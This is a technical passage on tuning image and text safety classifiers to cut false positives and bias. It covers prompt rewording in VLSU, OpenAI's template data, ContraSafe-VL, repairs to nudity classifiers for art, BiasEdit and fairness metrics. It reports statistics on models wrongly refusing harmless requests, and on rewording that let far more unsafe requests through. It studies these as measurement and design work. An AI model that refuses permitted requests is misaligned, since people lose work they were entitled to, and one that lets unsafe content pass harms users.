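Changing a model's instructions so that it blocks fewer harmless requests can also let many more unsafe ones through. *VLSU* (Palaskar et al., 2026), a test of how models judge images and text together, found that rewording Gemini-1.5's instructions reduced the share of borderline requests it wrongly blocked from 62.4% to 10.4%. The share of unsafe requests it refused also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%, so five times as many got through. Gemini-1.5 is an old model, and newer ones may handle such instructions better.

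### Harmful examples as well as harmless ones

A developer can make retraining less risky by adding harmful and harmless examples that share the same feature. OpenAI did this for text after an early version of its moderation model classified the words "black women" as hateful. The company wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe.

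Adding 69,000 of these synthetic examples raised an earlier version's score on hateful text from 0.417 to 0.551, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper behind this result, suggests that the contrast taught the model that neither an insult nor the name of a group is hateful by itself.

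Precision and recall improved overall, but this does not give the FPR for harmless sentences about Black women. According to the paper, balanced templates did not fully remove the bias. The model could still give higher hate scores to text containing "gay" and higher sexual scores to text containing "her".

After the same examples were added, the score for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. Graphic violence made up only about 0.25% of the company's traffic, so the drop may be partly noise, but a developer should check the other categories after any retraining. Real data helped more than templates did. When Markov and colleagues added 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic, the hate score rose to 0.843.

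None of this is evidence about images, since even the current model checks for hate only in text. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a closer test for images in *ContraSafe-VL*, with 10,115 pairs of images in which the same question is safe with one image and unsafe with the other. They edited some safe images to make them unsafe and some unsafe images to make them safe, so a model could not simply learn to associate traces of editing with danger.

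A vision-language model trained with these pairs achieved a better balance between safety and over-refusal than one trained on the same kind of data without them. Trained on the full dataset of 53,101 examples, it gave harmless answers to 96.9% of unsafe requests and refused 6.3% of harmless ones. With only 1,000 examples, it refused fewer harmless requests (4.1%) but gave harmless answers to only 87.9% of unsafe ones. These results may be somewhat inflated, because two of the three models that labelled the training pairs also judged the answers, one for harm and the other for refusals.

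*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports using a similar mixture of training data for models that locate objects in pictures. Its mixture combines harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary tasks. Removing the harmless lookalikes caused a different failure from removing the ordinary tasks.

### Two repairs for artistic nudes

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* audited three nudity classifiers, then tried to repair them by retraining each one on about 3,000 nudes from WikiArt, labelled safe, and about 2,900 pornographic images, labelled unsafe. It tested the retrained classifiers on 145 other images of each kind and on the 143 contemporary works that platforms had removed.

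All three classifiers then correctly judged more than 95% of the WikiArt nudes and more than 95% of the pornography. This was a large improvement for OpenNSFW2, which had originally passed only about 59% of the nudes in this test. The results for the removed works were much worse.

| | Removed works blocked, before and after | Pornography caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7%, 35.7% | 95.2%, over 95% |
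| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9%, 42.1% | 93.8%, over 95% |
| Private Detector | 21.5%, 42.1% | 74.5%, over 95% |

Private Detector became much better at catching pornography but blocked nearly twice as many of the removed works. This may be because the classifiers learned to tell paintings from photographs. The WikiArt nudes are probably mostly paintings and the pornography mostly photographic, while two-thirds of the removed works are photographs or photorealistic drawings. If they did, the repaired classifiers might also let through painted pornography, but the test doesn't measure recall on painted pornography separately.

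The team also tried a classifier that needs no training. It compares an image's CLIP embedding with ten phrases, five for art (such as "Fine Art Nudity") and five for pornography (such as "Obscene Nudity"), and gives the closest phrases the most weight. It blocked 15.3% of the removed works and 2.1% of the WikiArt nudes, far fewer than NudeNet did. But it missed 17.2% of the pornographic images, about four times the 4.2% that NudeNet missed in the same set. Most of the images it missed showed women in refined poses and lighting, and none showed intercourse. Of the harmful images, these look the most like art, so we would expect a classifier that blocks less art to miss them.

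A developer could instead use the CLIP classifier as a second check on the images that NudeNet blocks, so that an image stays blocked only if both classifiers block it. The FPR on the removed works would be at most 15.3%, and recall on the pornography would be between 78.6% and 82.8%. This second check would let through a larger share of harmful images than the one in the swimwear example, because it is much less accurate.

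### Editing the training images

If a cluster exists because a harmless feature usually appears with harmful content in the training data, a developer can edit the training images to break the link. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, automate this in three steps:

1. A vision-language model lists keywords for every training image. For each class, the program picks the keyword that is more common in that class and tells it the most about which images belong there.
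2. An image editor makes two copies of each image. One changes the linked feature and keeps the class, and the other changes the class and keeps the feature.
3. The developer trains the classifier on the original and edited images together.

Suppose most explicit training images show a beach. BiasEdit would move some of the scenes indoors and turn others into harmless beach pictures.

The team tested the method on four standard image sets in which every training image followed a misleading pattern, such as waterbirds on water and land birds on land. The table gives accuracy before and after the repair.

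| Task | Images that break the pattern | Images that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.6%, 91.3% | 100.0%, 96.6% |
| Young or old faces | 38.0%, 62.5% | 99.3%, 98.9% |
| Dogs or cats | 20.0%, 59.0% | 97.3%, 96.9% |
| Waterbirds or land birds | 21.7%, 58.3% | 95.1%, 91.5% |

The repair helped a great deal and lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points on images that follow the pattern. But an accuracy of 58% to 63% is still poor in the three tasks with two classes, because guessing would be right half the time. Real training sets usually contain at least a few images that break the pattern, which should make the problem easier.

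Editing existing images worked better than generating new ones from text descriptions. On the faces, average accuracy over both groups of images rose from 68.6% to 80.7% with edited images but fell to 62.0% with generated ones. The team suggests that text descriptions lose details such as pose and camera angle.

These experiments did not test BiasEdit on a safety classifier. For such a classifier, the images that break the pattern would include harmless beach pictures and explicit indoor ones, so higher accuracy on them could mean fewer false positives, fewer misses or both. A developer would need to report false positives and misses separately.

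### Equal treatment of pairs and equal error rates

After a repair, a developer can test for bias with paired edits or by comparing error rates between groups of real photographs. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a classifier can do well on the paired test and still have very different error rates across groups.

A classifier is counterfactually fair if it gives every image and its edited copy the same answer. Jung and colleagues measure departures from this by the flip rate. Their standard for group fairness is "equalized odds", meaning that images with the same true label have the same chance of each answer in both groups. For a safety classifier, the groups must have equal FPRs and equal recall, so the measure becomes

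group gap = the larger of |FPR₁ − FPR₂| and |recall₁ − recall₂|

The two standards can come apart because of features that are more common in one group but that the edit leaves alone. Suppose a classifier blocks 10% of harmless pictures of people with long hair and 1% of those with short hair, whatever their sex. Editing a man's face to look female does not lengthen his hair, so the flip rate is zero. If 80% of the women and 10% of the men have long hair, then

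FPR for women = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%

FPR for men = 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

The team proves a limit on this gap for counterfactually fair classifiers, given its assumptions about how the features are related. The gap cannot exceed the largest change that the correlated feature can cause in the classifier's answers, averaged over images with the same true label. In the example, hair length changes the FPR by 9 points, and the gap is 6.3 points. If the classifier ignored hair length, the gap would be zero.

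To test the idea, the team edited the apparent sex of people in photographs from two standard face datasets, CelebA and LFW. Human reviewers kept 230 pairs of original and edited photographs from CelebA and 144 from LFW. The team then compared three ways of training a classifier to recognise blond hair in CelebA. One penalises the classifier for giving different answers to the two versions of an image. Another, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CKD), trains the classifier to match the average of an ordinary classifier's internal outputs for the two versions.

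| Training method | Flip rate | Group gap | Answers changed by editing hair length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% | 95.5% |
| Penalty for different answers | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% | 94.1% |
| CKD | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% | 93.1% |

The penalty cut the flip rate by three-quarters but did not reduce the group gap. The small rise in the gap could be chance, since the ordinary classifier's gap varied by more than that between training runs. The hair-length results suggest that the gap may have persisted because a classifier that can no longer use sex as a shortcut relies more on features associated with sex. CKD reduced both the flip rate and the gap, but it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

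Success on the group test does not guarantee success on the paired test either. For smile recognition on LFW, one group-fairness method reduced the gap from 7.7 to 2.2 points but the flip rate only from 18.1% to 16.1%.

The argument also applies to safety classifiers, although these experiments did not involve any. A developer whose classifier has passed only the paired test should measure FPR and recall for each group on real images. If a gap remains, they should look for features that the edit left unchanged, such as hair, clothing or framing. Jung and colleagues suggest training simple classifiers on the repaired model's internal representation to see which of these features it still encodes strongly.

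A developer whose classifier has passed only the group test should also run paired edits, because equal averages can hide decisions that depend on the attribute. For example, the classifier might wrongly block pictures of women in swimwear as often as pictures of men in hospital gowns. The FPRs for women and men would match until the mix of pictures changed, but even while they matched, the classifier would keep blocking a swimwear seller's harmless photographs of women.
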